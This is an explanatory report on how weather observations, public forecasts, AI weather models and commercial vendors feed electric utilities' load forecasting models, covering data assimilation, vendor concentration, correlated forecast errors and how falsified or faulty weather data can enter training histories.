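# Weather data and pretrained models as a training-data supply chain for electric utilities

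## How weather data reaches a utility's forecasting models

An electric utility delivers power to homes and businesses, and a grid operator balances generation and consumption across a region from minute to minute. Both need forecasts because many power stations take hours to start and storing electricity in bulk is expensive. They make many of these forecasts with statistical or machine-learning models fitted to years of past weather and electricity use, which then predict tomorrow's use from the weather forecast. The utility meters electricity use itself but gets weather data from public forecasting centres, private companies and networks of instruments. More and more of this weather data is the output of models that somebody else trained.

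### What utilities forecast

A utility's forecasting models mainly predict load, the total power that customers draw at a given moment. Temperature affects load through air conditioning and heating. Motley writes in *Reliability and the growing importance of forecasting*, an account of the work at California's grid operator, that temperature was once the main variable a load forecaster needed. Rooftop solar panels made forecasting harder because they reduce demand on the grid on bright afternoons, and that demand returns when clouds pass over. Forecasters therefore now use cloud cover and wind as well as temperature.

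Operators also forecast the output of wind and solar farms. Solar forecasts depend mainly on irradiance, the sunlight reaching the panels. Clouds reduce it, and so does smoke, sometimes hundreds of miles from the fire. Wind forecasts depend mainly on wind speed at the height of the turbine, around 100 metres up, where few weather stations take measurements. Between the speed at which a turbine starts and the speed at which it reaches full output, power rises roughly with the cube of wind speed, so a wind speed forecast that is 10% too high gives a power forecast about 33% too high.

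The third use of weather data is predicting storm outages. A utility compares the gusts, ice and lightning of past storms with its own damage records, estimates how many lines the next storm will bring down, and places repair crews beforehand. Severe storms are rare, so outage models have few examples to learn from. Load models have the same problem to a lesser degree. The *Load Forecasting Initiative* from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, notes that methods with good average accuracy can struggle in extreme events such as the winter storm of December 2022.

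### One temperature reading, from thermometer to model

Suppose a thermometer at an airport reads 31 °C at three in the afternoon on 14 July. (This reading and the numbers derived from it are invented.) The station adds the time and location and sends the reading to the national weather service, which checks it, stores it and shares it with other countries' services. One copy stays in the archive of station observations, where anyone can get it nearly unchanged. Another is used to make the next forecast.

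A forecast has to start from the present state of the atmosphere everywhere, and instruments cover only parts of it. Forecasting centres fill the gaps by data assimilation. They take a short-range forecast from a few hours earlier, known as the background, and correct it with new observations from weather stations, satellites, radar and aircraft, the sources that EPRI's *Guidance on Numerical Weather Prediction Models and Data Sources* (2024) lists. For a single value at a single place, the arithmetic is:

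analysis = background + K × (observation − background), where K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

Here σ_b is the typical error of the background and σ_o the typical error of the observation. If the background is 29 °C, the observation is 31 °C, and both typically miss by 1 °C, K is 0.5 and the analysis is 30 °C. If the background typically misses by only 0.5 °C, K drops to 0.2 and the analysis is 29.4 °C. In both cases the observation moves the analysis toward 31 °C, but the analysis does not keep the reading itself. Operational systems solve this for millions of values together, and one observation also adjusts the estimate at neighbouring places.

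The centre computes a forecast from the analysis in one of two ways. Numerical weather prediction (NWP) uses the physics of the atmosphere to calculate its state forward in small time steps, usually on a supercomputer. An AI weather model skips the physics and uses what it has learned from decades of past weather about how one state tends to follow another. It still starts from the analysis, so it depends on the same assimilation step and instruments as NWP. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the AI system receives fresh initial conditions every six hours, according to an ECMWF text reposted by GeoGarage (2025).

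Few utilities would want to use a global model's raw output, because it describes grid squares several kilometres wide and has persistent errors, such as running too cool in one valley all summer. So someone blends several models and corrects them. In a webinar on its own blend, the US National Weather Service (2026) said the usual method is to calibrate each model against a recent analysis of the actual weather, then give more weight to the models that have lately done better. If forecasts for the airport have run 0.8 °C too low this month, the correction adds 0.8 °C. The analysis also draws on station readings, so our thermometer affects the forecast through this correction as well as through the starting state.

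Weather vendors, companies that sell processed observations or forecasts, do similar work using their own methods. When EPRI had nine commercial providers forecast the output of four solar sites for three months, accuracy varied widely among the providers. A large buyer may use several suppliers. Motley describes meteorologists in California who compare ten sources of temperature forecasts and then write their own.

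Forecasts travel as large files in a format called GRIB, which the utility or its vendor downloads from a government server or a cloud copy, or receives by satellite. The US National Weather Service has proposed ending its satellite broadcast as early as 31 August 2027 in favour of cloud services (*Public Information Statement 26-63*, 2026). The receiving program has to decode each file correctly, and mistakes are easy to make because conventions differ. EPRI warns that ECMWF gives solar radiation as energy, in joules per square metre, while the American models give it as power, in watts per square metre. Over one hour the two numbers differ by a factor of 3,600. An error that large is much easier to catch than a temperature filed under the wrong hour.

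Finally, the utility stores the delivered temperature with the load it metered for the same hour, and it fits a model to years of these pairs, its training history. In a very simple model, each degree above 18 °C might add 60 megawatts (MW) of afternoon load, so 31 °C would add 780 MW. The airport reading slightly affects the estimate of 60 MW per degree, which shapes every summer forecast until the utility fits the model again. Some utilities now start from a pretrained forecasting model, which a third party has already trained on many other series, and fit little or nothing themselves.

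### The public forecasts in operation

Vendors build much of what they sell on a few public systems, which change more often than a buyer might expect. The tables in EPRI's guide, from January 2024, are already out of date.

The American systems belong to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the National Weather Service. Its Global Forecast System (GFS) produces a global forecast every six hours, reaching up to 16 days ahead. The GFS changes infrequently. NOAA's *List of GFS Implementations* dates version 16 to March 2021, and in April 2026 the agency asked for comments on a move to version 17 (National Weather Service, *Public Information Statement 26-29*, 2026). For forecasts of the next day or two, American utilities can use the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), which starts a new forecast every hour on a 3-kilometre grid. Four runs a day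 reach 48 hours ahead, and the rest reach 18 hours.

On 3 November 2026, NOAA put a successor to HRRR into service, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS). It covers all of North America at the same 3-kilometre resolution as HRRR and also updates hourly. The launch date had slipped repeatedly. EPRI expected late 2024, the National Weather Service (2025) aimed for early 2026, and the NOAA scientist Turner gave 31 August in slides. EPRI had also expected HRRR to be retired within six months of the launch. HRRR remains in service, though the National Weather Service (2026) said in a June webinar that it is not being retired "for now".

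An older regional model, the North American Mesoscale system (NAM), was retired. AIN's *NWS Retired Text-Based Winds and Temperatures Aloft Tables for U.S. Nov 3* (2026) reported that a long-standing table of winds for pilots ended because NAM had supplied its data. A utility whose vendor built a product on NAM is in the same position as those pilots, except that it may never have known the product depended on NAM.

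The National Blend of Models is NOAA's combined and corrected forecast, and probably the nearest public equivalent to a vendor's product. It uses American, Australian, Canadian and ECMWF systems, according to NOAA's *National Blend of Models*. Version 5.0, which went live on 5 May 2026, added two AI weather models as inputs (NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0*, 2026). Anyone who uses the Blend therefore now uses AI output, whether or not they chose to.

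ECMWF, an intergovernmental centre, runs a physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), on a 9-kilometre global grid, and an AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which entered regular service in February 2025. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the IFS to Cycle 50r1 and the AIFS to version 2 (ECMWF, 2026). It also dropped its separate high-resolution forecast, HRES, because it duplicated one run in ECMWF's ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points whose spread indicates the uncertainty. HRES was one of the two global forecasts in EPRI's main table two years earlier.

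NOAA followed with its own AI systems in December 2025. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) describes a single forecast (AIGFS), an ensemble, and a hybrid that combines the AI ensemble with the physics-based one. The AI ensemble needs only 9% of the computing that its physics-based counterpart uses, according to figures reprinted in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, which helps explain the speed of adoption. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* describes the ensemble as Google DeepMind's GraphCast model, fine-tuned (trained further) on NOAA's own analyses. The agency upgraded AIGFS in July after training it further on four years of such analyses, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026). Private developers also offer AI forecasts directly. Google, for example,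 put a new model on its cloud service in September, as announced in its *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026).

### What a model can learn from

A utility can assemble ten years of past weather data from station observations, a reanalysis or archived forecasts. These sources differ even for the same hour and place.

Station observations are direct readings of the weather and come closest to what customers felt. However, stations move, break and leave gaps in their records, and many places have no station nearby.

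A reanalysis is a consistent reconstruction of past weather. A weather centre assimilates decades of old observations again with one fixed system, so that changes in the record reflect the weather or the instruments, not software upgrades. ECMWF's ERA5, the most used reanalysis, has a value for every hour and every grid square on Earth. EPRI trained load models for 75 areas of the United States over the years 2000 to 2023, using ERA5 temperature and sunlight data for all of them. ECMWF (2026) lists March 2026 as the start of production for ERA5's successor, ERA6.

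Archived forecasts, which are stored as the centre issued them, errors included, are the hardest to obtain later. The official NOAA source for HRRR that EPRI listed in January 2024 held only the past two days of files. Anyone who wanted older files needed either their own saved copies or an archive on a commercial cloud service, the longest of which went back to 2014. Model changes also make the record inconsistent. On 27 June 2023, ECMWF's ensemble went from an 18-kilometre grid to a 9-kilometre one, so its forecasts from before and after that day are not fully comparable.

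For three o'clock on 14 July, the station archive holds 31 °C. The ERA5 reanalysis might hold 30 °C, since it combines the reading with a background estimate and describes a whole grid square. The previous day's forecast might hold 29.5 °C, and it was issued before the reading was taken. A false reading would appear unchanged in the station archive, have a weaker effect on the reanalysis, and could affect only those archived forecasts issued afterwards.

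### Training on the weather, running on the forecast

To predict tomorrow's load, a utility must give its model a forecast of tomorrow's temperature. If the utility trained the model on observations or on ERA5, the model will run on a kind of data it wasn't trained on.

Researchers mostly avoid this problem. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) predicted the load of the German grid operator TransnetBW a day ahead in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*. Their weather covariates (inputs other than past load) were temperature and sunlight from ERA5, in both training and testing. They acknowledge that ERA5 is not available at prediction time, and say that using it as a "perfect" forecast is common where no archive of real forecasts exists. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but the resulting errors assume that tomorrow's weather is known,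 so a utility should expect larger ones in practice.

Part of the extra error comes from bias in the weather forecasts. If forecasts for a city run 1 °C too cool, the model, which adds 60 MW of load per degree, will predict 60 MW too little every hot afternoon. A model trained on archived forecasts would have learned to correct for this bias, because its training data paired the same cool forecasts with actual loads.

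The other part is noise, and it is less obvious. Write the forecast as F = T + e, where T is the true temperature and e an error unrelated to it. If load rises by β for each degree of T, the best straight-line prediction from F has a smaller slope:

β × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

Suppose afternoon temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 °C, and forecast errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Real temperature variation then accounts for 16/20 of the variance in the forecasts. If load rises 60 MW per degree of actual temperature, the model should predict a rise of 48 MW per degree of forecast temperature. A model trained on observed weather uses 60 MW and so overreacts to forecasts. The effect is smaller where the forecaster has already pulled uncertain forecasts towards normal values, as good statistical correction tends to do.

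Training on archived forecasts is the obvious solution, but the model then learns the characteristics of one version of one forecasting system. An upgrade to that system can immediately make what the model learned out of date.

AI weather models can suffer from the same mismatch at an earlier step in the supply chain. ECMWF trained the AIFS on ERA5 and then fine-tuned it on analyses from its operational system, the IFS. After an IFS upgrade changed the soil moisture in those analyses, the AIFS began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system. In its slides, ECMWF (2026) calls this fault "rain pox" and traces it partly to the soil moisture change. Before the next upgrade, ECMWF checked how the AIFS would be affected. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the existing AIFS performed worse when it started from the new analysis, and that the developers retrained it using five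 months of prototype data. ECMWF then released the new ensemble version of the AIFS on the same day as the new IFS.

### Poisoning, input manipulation and honest error

Weather records routinely contain honest errors, meaning data that is wrong without anyone intending it. Deliberate falsification is called poisoning when the data will be used to train a model, and input manipulation when the data is fed to a model that is already trained.

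A single false value can act first as input manipulation and later as data poisoning. Suppose that on 14 July somebody alters a forecast on its way to the utility, raising the temperature for three o'clock the next day from 31 °C to 36 °C. The utility's model adds 60 MW for each of the five false degrees, so the operator plans for 300 MW of load that never appears. The input manipulation is over by the evening of the 15th, but the utility archives every forecast it receives. In October it refits its model on the archive, which now pairs 36 °C with the load that customers drew at 31 °C. This shifts the model slightly towards underestimating the effect of heat, without any further action by the attacker. One such row among thousands would hardly matter, but a season of them might.

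The date of a false weather reading can determine whether it corrupts a model's training or only its forecasts. Hertel and colleagues trained their conventional models on data up to September 2023 and tested them on the year from October 2024. A false temperature for July 2025 would have spoiled some test forecasts but left the fitted models unchanged until someone refitted them on data that included that month.

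The choice of weather history determines which of these paths is open. Training on station observations keeps falsified forecasts out of a utility's training history, but it lets in falsified station readings at full strength. Those readings may go unnoticed, because they need never have been used in a live forecast, where a 300 MW miss would have led someone to investigate.

Accidental errors reach utilities by the same paths as falsified data. On 28 July 2026 the agency corrected the National Blend, which had been giving anomalous temperatures, notably near coasts and along the Great Lakes (National Weather Service, *Service Change Notice 26-70*, 2026). The correction applied to new runs, so a utility that had been archiving the Blend for those areas still has the anomalous values in its history unless it went back and fixed them. It could use the public notice to find them, whereas a falsified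 temperature comes with no notice and looks like any other value in the archive.

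## Tracing each feed to its origin and measuring concentration

A utility that buys temperature forecasts from four companies can still depend on a single source. If all four used the National Blend, they may all have delivered the false temperatures that NOAA corrected in July 2026, and the utility would have seen its four suppliers agree closely. To learn how many sources it has, the utility has to trace each feed to its origin, meaning the organisation or instrument network that first produced the data.

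### Making the list

The first step is to list every feed that any forecasting model uses. The list includes the live forecast and sources that are easier to overlook: the historical weather data used for training, the feed into the backup system, and whatever control room operators check before overriding the model.

A list of weather feeds that covers only the main forecasting system can miss a backup's reliance on a single provider. Shortly before a winter storm in December 2022, ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, upgraded its main load forecasting software, made by Itron. The new version could draw on any available weather model. According to ERCOT, the upgrade also made the software double-count the effect of holidays, though Itron denied that the software was at fault. ERCOT therefore relied on other forecasts during the storm. Its backup system from General Electric could use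 only one weather provider, and an ERCOT forecaster said that its errors were higher than the Itron models would have produced, as S&P Global (2023) reported.

A grid operator can also get weather data secondhand from utilities. MISO, the operator for much of the American Midwest, requires local utilities to provide at least five years of past load and weather data, according to PCI Energy Solutions (2025). Each utility may have used a different weather source, so MISO should ask utilities the same questions it asks its own vendors.

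To trace a feed to its origin, a utility needs to know which models and versions the feed uses, and which stations supply the observations and corrections. If the vendor runs an AI weather model, the utility also needs to know what data the vendor trained it on. Finally, it needs to know which source the feed switches to when the usual one fails.

Some companies publish much of this. OpenWeather has a table listing each model's originating agency, grid, schedule, coverage and status. A utility could use the same layout for its own inventory. Pirate Weather, a small forecast service, publishes the order in which it tries its sources. For most weather elements it starts with the National Blend, then tries HRRR, then ECMWF's physics model, and finally a German weather service product. An interruption at NOAA could therefore change the origin of this feed from one hour to the next while the files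 looked the same.

A long list of models can overstate how many matter to a particular forecast. Weatherbit names ten, but several of them add little to a temperature forecast in Ohio. AROME covers France and its surroundings, while CAMS and SILAM are mainly air-quality systems. The list also includes NAM, which NOAA has retired. Similarly, the weather company meteoblue announced that it had added ECMWF's HRES forecast (michaelaschloegl, in *ECMWF HRES Model now available*), but ECMWF has since dropped HRES as a separate product. A utility should date every answer it receives and ask again after each major upgrade at a forecasting centre.

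If the contract obliges a vendor to disclose its sources, all this takes a few emails. If not, the utility can check its own archive for errors that match a documented fault in a possible source. For example, NOAA's July notice identified coasts and the Great Lakes as places where the Blend had gone wrong, so a utility can compare the vendor's archived forecasts for those places with the Blend's, before and after the correction. If both were off by similar amounts in the same hours, the vendor was probably using the Blend. The lack of a match is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because the vendor could have noticed the fault and removed it.

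The answers go into a diagram that traces the utility's models back to the origins of their data. Each line should be labelled with what the supplier contributes, such as starting conditions, training data, observations or file hosting. The labels matter because suppliers fail in different ways. When a cloud host goes down, the feed usually stops and somebody notices, but a bad analysis at a forecasting centre produces a complete file with wrong numbers, which is harder to notice.

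### PJM, ISO New England and Amperon

PJM runs the grid in 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. In PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026), each of 21 zones gets its weather data from one or more of 28 stations, with fixed weights supplied by the local distribution companies. Eleven zones use a single station. O'Hare airport provides all the data for ComEd, the zone around Chicago, and Philadelphia's airport provides all of it for PECO. Newark's airport provides all the data for two zones and three quarters for a third.

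These weights belong to PJM's long-term model, which planners use to estimate peaks years ahead. The control room does not use it to schedule power stations for the next day. The model uses observed weather from 1994 to 2024. PJM runs each of those 31 years in 13 versions, shifting the weather by up to six days in either direction so that a heatwave falls on different days of the week. This produces 403 simulations of each future year. A false hot day in the O'Hare record would appear in 13 of them and would also affect PJM's estimate of how load in the zone responds to heat.

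In the "Vendor Data" part of the supplement, PJM names Moody's Analytics as its source for economic forecasts, Itron for appliance data, S&P Global for rooftop solar and batteries, and UL for estimates of solar output. PJM also traces Itron's figures to a public source, the US Energy Information Administration, but it names no supplier for the station weather. It might get the readings directly from the government or from a reseller that fills gaps and changes suspicious values, and the difference matters to anyone checking the record. The solar estimates probably rely on weather data too, since UL needs some record of past sunlight to calculate them.

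PJM uses other suppliers for its short-term forecast. In a presentation, PJM (2023) described a weighted average of three weather vendors, adjusted for their performance, but did not name them. According to PJM's *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture*, the mix is meant to reduce weather-related errors. On the hottest weekdays in its data for 2021 and 2022, PJM's load rose by about 2,600 MW for each degree Fahrenheit, compared with about 400 MW at the temperatures where load responds least. If the three vendors had equal weights and one ran 3 °F too warm across the whole territory, the average would be 1 °F too warm. On one of those hottest weekdays, the load forecast would then be about 2,600 MW too high until a dispatcher corrected it.

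For years, ISO New England, which operates the grid in six states, used hourly weather data from eight cities. In 2023 it began expanding the list to 23. The operator's *ISO-NE weather forecast improvements aid grid operations* gives Bedford, Massachusetts, as an example of what the original data missed. Bedford is only 15 miles from Boston, but their temperatures can differ by as much as 30 °F. ISO New England also added solar irradiance, precipitation, wind direction and another measure of humidity.

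The new data comes from National Weather Service stations and reaches the operator through third-party vendors. Using more stations makes the forecast less sensitive to one broken or tampered thermometer, but all 23 stations belong to the same network, and their data passes through a vendor's processing. An error in the network or in that processing could reach every city at once.

An older Utility Dive survey of grid operators describes these vendors as undisclosed. ISO New England's *List of Weather-BTMPV-Wind Forecast Vendors* has 17 entries, covering weather, wind and rooftop solar, but doesn't mark which ones the operator buys from. The list also shows how hard it is to trace ownership. StormGeo's entry carries the note "DNV Sub?", so the compiler was evidently unsure whether StormGeo belonged to DNV, which has its own entry.

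A utility can also get weather data indirectly, through a load forecast it buys. Amperon, which sells such forecasts, lists four weather sources in its brochure. AG2 is the default, and customers can add DTN, the National Blend and, in Texas, Spire for an extra charge. The National Blend is a public NOAA product that already contains ECMWF forecasts, so a customer who adds it to a commercial forecast may get some of the same content twice. Spire seems the most likely to add new information because it operates its own small satellites, although its forecasts may also rely on public data.

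The brochure also advertises more than 40,000 weather points, spaced every 5 kilometres and every kilometre in dense areas. A system calculates the weather at these points, so there need not be a thermometer at each one. The same caution applies to CustomWeather's 85,000 forecast locations. A vendor can calculate weather for any number of points from one global forecast, so the number of points is a poor guide to the number of origins.

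### The vendor market

Weather suppliers include both large general companies and specialists. The Weather Company, AccuWeather and DTN sell broad forecasting services. Vaisala built its business on instruments, Meteomatics runs a European weather model and a fleet of weather drones, and Tomorrow.io sells forecasts and supplies observations to NOAA. ISO New England's list includes several smaller firms that concentrate on wind and solar power, as well as Germany's national weather service.

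Published market shares do little to show who supplies utilities. McErlaine (2025), in *Weather Forecasting Services in the US Industry Data and Analysis*, describes a highly fragmented industry in which no company holds more than 5% of the market. The same page gives figures of more than 43,000 businesses and a $10.2 billion American market in 2026. IMARC Group's *Top 11 Weather Forecasting Services Companies in the World* presents AccuWeather, The Weather Company and DTN as three dominant players in a world market worth $2.5 billion in 2025. The American figure is about four times the world figure, so the two publishers must be counting very different things. Company revenue doesn't show who supplies utilities either. Vaisala's reported net sales of €597 million for 2025 (Vaisala (2026)), for example, include measuring instruments for industry.

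The most useful concentration figure in the sources is for forecasting software. Itron estimated in 2023 that its programs forecast about 65% of peak load across nine North American grid operators. An error in those programs could spread widely even if every operator used different weather data, so Itron belongs on the dependency diagram even though it doesn't originate the weather data.

Evidence on how many vendors a utility typically uses is old. In a 2016 survey of 109 respondents, mostly from investor-owned utilities, 73% used at least one commercial service and 11% used three or four (Electric Energy Online). In response to a separate question, 31% said they relied only on public forecasts. Only 30% statistically compared forecasts with what happened afterwards, which is also the first step in checking whether suppliers make the same mistakes.

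Acquisitions keep changing the companies on ISO New England's list. Vaisala agreed in June 2026 to buy Atmo, a San Francisco developer of AI weather models, for at least $70 million in cash and stock, according to RTTNews' *Vaisala To Buy AI Weather Forecasting Firm Atmo*. The deal closed on 28 October (Vaisala), so one group now makes weather instruments, sells data and develops AI forecasts. CustomWeather, also on the list, now belongs to Moonshot Partners, an investment firm founded in 2025 that is looking to buy more weather and climate data companies.

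Earlier deals had already joined other suppliers. Pelmorex, a Canadian company, took a majority stake in Weather Source (Pelmorex's *Majority Investment in Weather Source*). DTN combined with the European firm MeteoGroup to form what Meteorological Technology International described as the largest private weather company (*MeteoGroup and DTN join forces to become largest private weather company*). A merger does not immediately change the data. The two brands can run separate systems for years, or the new owner can move both onto one system and keep the product names. A utility with contracts for both brands should ask the owner which it plans to do.

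### How far vendors rest on ECMWF and NOAA

Nearly every private forecasting company relies on NOAA's raw data, according to Axios' *Possible NOAA layoffs alarm broader weather forecasting community* (2025). Much of that data comes from the agency's satellites and ground stations. The National Weather Service has called its work the foundation of a private weather industry then worth an estimated $7 billion.

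Many vendors also depend on the public centres' finished forecasts. Meteomatics offers ECMWF's IFS and NOAA's GFS by name, and uses terrain and land-use data to refine its output to a grid of about 90 metres. Pelmorex advertises data from "the world's top modeling agencies", and one of its examples is a system that uses HRRR to tilt solar panels out of the way of hail and wind. ECMWF makes this kind of resale easy by licensing a free subset of its physics and AI forecasts for commercial use and redistribution with attribution (ECMWF).

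This is reasonable, since good local corrections are worth paying for and few companies could afford to build a global observing system. But the corrections mostly remove small, persistent errors. If the global forecast puts a cold front in the wrong place, a finer grid will still show it in the wrong place, but in more detail.

Running one's own weather model removes only some of the dependence on outside forecasts. Meteomatics runs EURO1k every hour and feeds it observations that include readings from its own drones. But the model covers only Europe, so it needs values at its edges, known as boundary conditions, which come from ECMWF's IFS, according to a Meteomatics brochure. A forecast for the next few hours depends mostly on the weather already inside the model's area. By the end of EURO1k's 72-hour range, an Atlantic storm that began outside that area may have crossed much of Europe.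 A tracing diagram should therefore show a stronger link to ECMWF for the third day than for the first few hours.

AI weather models can depend on ECMWF for both their training data and their starting state. Meteomatics offers a refined version of forecasts based on FourCastNet, an AI weather model trained on ECMWF's ERA5 dataset. All four AI models in a Meteomatics comparison start from ECMWF's IFS, so an error in that starting state would enter all four forecasts, whichever model a customer chooses.

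NOAA's AI ensemble also depends partly on European data, because it uses a fine-tuned version of GraphCast, which was originally trained on ECMWF's ERA5. Its forecasts aren't copies of ECMWF's, since the starting conditions and later training differ, but it would be wrong to count them as wholly independent.

New sources of training data add links to the supply chain. In April 2026, The Weather Company licensed from the American research organisation MITRE a high-resolution dataset for training AI weather models, called Weather 1K (MITRE (2026)). The diagram for any resulting forecast should include this dataset and trace it back to whatever MITRE used to make it.

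Delivery depends on a few companies too. EPRI listed copies of the main NOAA forecasts at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Having three copies helps if one company has an outage, but they are less interchangeable for training because they cover different periods. In EPRI's list, Amazon kept GFS forecasts from 2021 onwards and Google from 2023, while Microsoft kept only the past 30 days. All three host what NOAA sends them, so comparing their files could reveal damage at one host but not an error NOAA made before sending the files.

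### Staffing cuts, missing balloons and a faulty blend

Events at NOAA since early 2025 have strained this dependence. Axios reported in March that the prospect of layoffs had alarmed private forecasters. In July, Fortune (2025) described chronic staffing shortages at the National Weather Service following cuts. At least a dozen of the service's balloon launch sites, including Kotzebue in Alaska, were idle, according to EHN's *Staffing cuts push NOAA to buy weather data*. Weather balloons measure temperature, humidity and wind as they rise, and forecasting centres around the world use the readings.

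Suppose a utility had protected itself by buying one forecast based on NOAA and another based on ECMWF. Both centres would have lost the readings from Kotzebue, and their forecasts might have become slightly worse together, with no new disagreement to warn the utility. How much worse is hard to say, because satellites and aircraft cover part of the gap and none of these reports measures the effect on forecast accuracy. The reports show that both centres depend on the same readings, but not that losing them made a load forecast worse.

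NOAA filled some of the gaps by buying observations from private companies. WindBorne, for example, sells it balloon data but owns the equipment. Undark's *In NOAA Cuts Fallout, Private Companies Fill Weather Data Gaps* (2025) also names Tomorrow.io, Saildrone and two others as suppliers. Former NOAA officials praised the new technology but wanted the agency to keep its own core instruments, such as balloons, partly to preserve the long climate record. Because of these purchases, a private company's readings may now enter NOAA's analysis and from there a competing vendor's product, so the origins of a utility's data can change even when its list of feeds doesn't.

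In 2026, one of the products that NOAA makes from these observations, the National Blend, developed a fault, and another, NAM, was retired. During the fault, users kept receiving files with believable but wrong temperatures. Pirate Weather uses the Blend as its first choice for most weather elements, and Amperon sells it as an option, so customers of either may have received the wrong values in the affected areas. Vendors that still used NAM had to replace it or lose part of their product.

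### Counting origins instead of vendors

A number makes it easier to compare one set of suppliers with another. Economists measure the concentration of a market by adding up the squares of the market shares, a sum known as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 if one supplier provides everything and 1/n if n suppliers have equal shares. For unequal shares, 1/H is the number of equal-share suppliers that would give the same concentration.

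PJM gives O'Hare 100% of the weather-station weight for its ComEd zone, so that zone's concentration index is 1. The AEP zone uses five stations with weights of 15.1%, 23.4%, 22.6%, 22.7% and 16.2%, for an index of 0.206. This is equivalent to about 4.8 equally weighted stations, so the AEP average is only slightly more concentrated than it would be with five equal weights.

Measuring concentration by vendor can mislead unless the calculation traces each vendor's forecasts to their origins. Suppose a utility takes an equal-weight average of four vendors' forecasts, and each vendor has said how much weight its blend gives to forecasts from ECMWF and from NOAA. The figures in this table are invented.

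| Vendor | Share of the utility's average | Content from ECMWF | Content from NOAA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25% | 70% | 30% |
| B | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| D | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| All four together | 100% | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The concentration index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 when counted by vendor, which is equivalent to four equal suppliers. It is 0.475² + 0.525² = 0.50 when counted by origin, equivalent to about two. Adding a fifth vendor with a similar mix would lower the vendor index to 0.20 but leave the origin index almost unchanged.

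Some vendors' answers will be incomplete. If vendor D refuses to say anything, the utility knows that 40% of its total comes from ECMWF and 35% from NOAA, but not where the remaining 25% comes from. It can still calculate upper and lower limits for the index. If D uses only ECMWF, the index is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, equivalent to 1.8 equal origins. If D has a single origin of its own, unconnected to the others, the index is 0.345, or 2.9 equal origins. A separate origin is rather unlikely in this market, so a cautious utility would assume D uses ECMWF until D answers.

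Even two is probably too high, because ECMWF and NOAA start from many of the same satellites, stations and balloons, and a vendor that reports "NOAA" may mean the National Blend, which includes ECMWF. The index also depends on how far back the tracing goes. With equal weights, ISO New England's move from 8 stations to 23 would lower its index from 0.125 to 0.043 when counted by station, but the index would stay at 1 when counted by network, because every station belongs to the National Weather Service. The station index is useful for judging the risk from one bad thermometer, and the network index for judging the risk from an error in the service's own processing.

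The index also doesn't measure how much harm each origin could do. Two feeds with equal shares may differ greatly in how often they go wrong and how easily someone could falsify them. The index is best for comparing purchases by whether a new contract would add an origin or only another supplier of data from an existing one.

### Why four forecasts may be little better than one

Averaging forecasts helps because when one is too warm and another too cool, some of the error cancels. Forecasts from vendors whose feeds share an origin tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same day, so averaging them removes little of the error.

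Suppose there are n forecasts, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. To find the variance of the average error, add the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between different vendors, then divide by n²:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If four vendors' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging their feeds cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single vendor's. The standard error, the square root of the variance, falls by half. If r is 0.8, the variance falls only to (1 + 3 × 0.8)/4 = 0.85 of a single vendor's, so a utility that pays for all four feeds reduces its standard error by only about 8%.

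Adding more vendors would hardly help. As n grows, the variance approaches r times the original, so at a correlation of 0.8 even a hundred vendors would reduce the standard error by at most 11%. Replacing one of the four forecasts with a less similar one may help more than adding several of the same kind.

Suppose, as an invented example, that four vendors' forecasts each typically miss by 2 °F on very hot days. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the forecasts cuts the typical miss to 1 °F. At PJM's figure of 2,600 MW per degree, that removes about 2,600 MW from the typical load error that comes from the weather. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still typically misses by 1.84 °F, and the load error falls by only about 400 MW.

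By this measure the four vendors are worth 4/3.4, or about 1.2 independent forecasts, compared with two by the origin index. The index measures where the content came from, while the correlation also reflects errors that separate centres share because they use the same observations or have difficulty forecasting the same kind of storm.

The 0.8 is only an example, and a utility can measure its own value. Using forecasts issued equally far ahead, it subtracts the observed temperature from each vendor's forecast for every hour of the past year or two, then calculates the correlation between the vendors' errors. It should repeat the calculation for the hottest and coldest days alone, because vendors whose errors differ in mild weather may make similar errors in a storm. A faulty thermometer can make the vendors look more alike than they are, because each wrong reading adds the same false error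 to every vendor's results. Repeating the test with a second nearby station would reveal this.

The winter storm of December 2022 suggests that shared failure is a real problem. ERCOT's vice president of system operations said the cold came "deeper and quicker than the national weather models were forecasting". Temperatures in New England also fell below the forecast as Arctic air moved further east than expected. PJM underestimated its peak on 23 December by 8%, but it blamed a load model that had no precedent for such a fast drop in temperature just before Christmas, so even a perfect weather forecast might not have prevented the miss.

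### Mean or median

Many utilities will combine their vendors' forecasts by taking the mean, perhaps giving more weight to vendors that have done well lately. The median is the usual defence against a vendor whose forecasts suddenly go wrong. It is the middle value, or the average of the middle two when the number of forecasts is even. The following invented forecasts are all for an afternoon that reaches 31 °C.

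| What went wrong | Four forecasts (°C) | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vendor | 30, 31, 31, 37 | 32.25 | 31 |
| An origin that three vendors share | 31, 36, 37, 37 | 35.25 | 36.5 |
| An origin that all four share | 36, 37, 37, 37 | 36.75 | 37 |

In the first row, the bad forecast doesn't affect the median, which would be the same whether that vendor forecast 37 °C or 57 °C. With the mean, a load model that adds 60 MW per degree would overpredict load by 75 MW.

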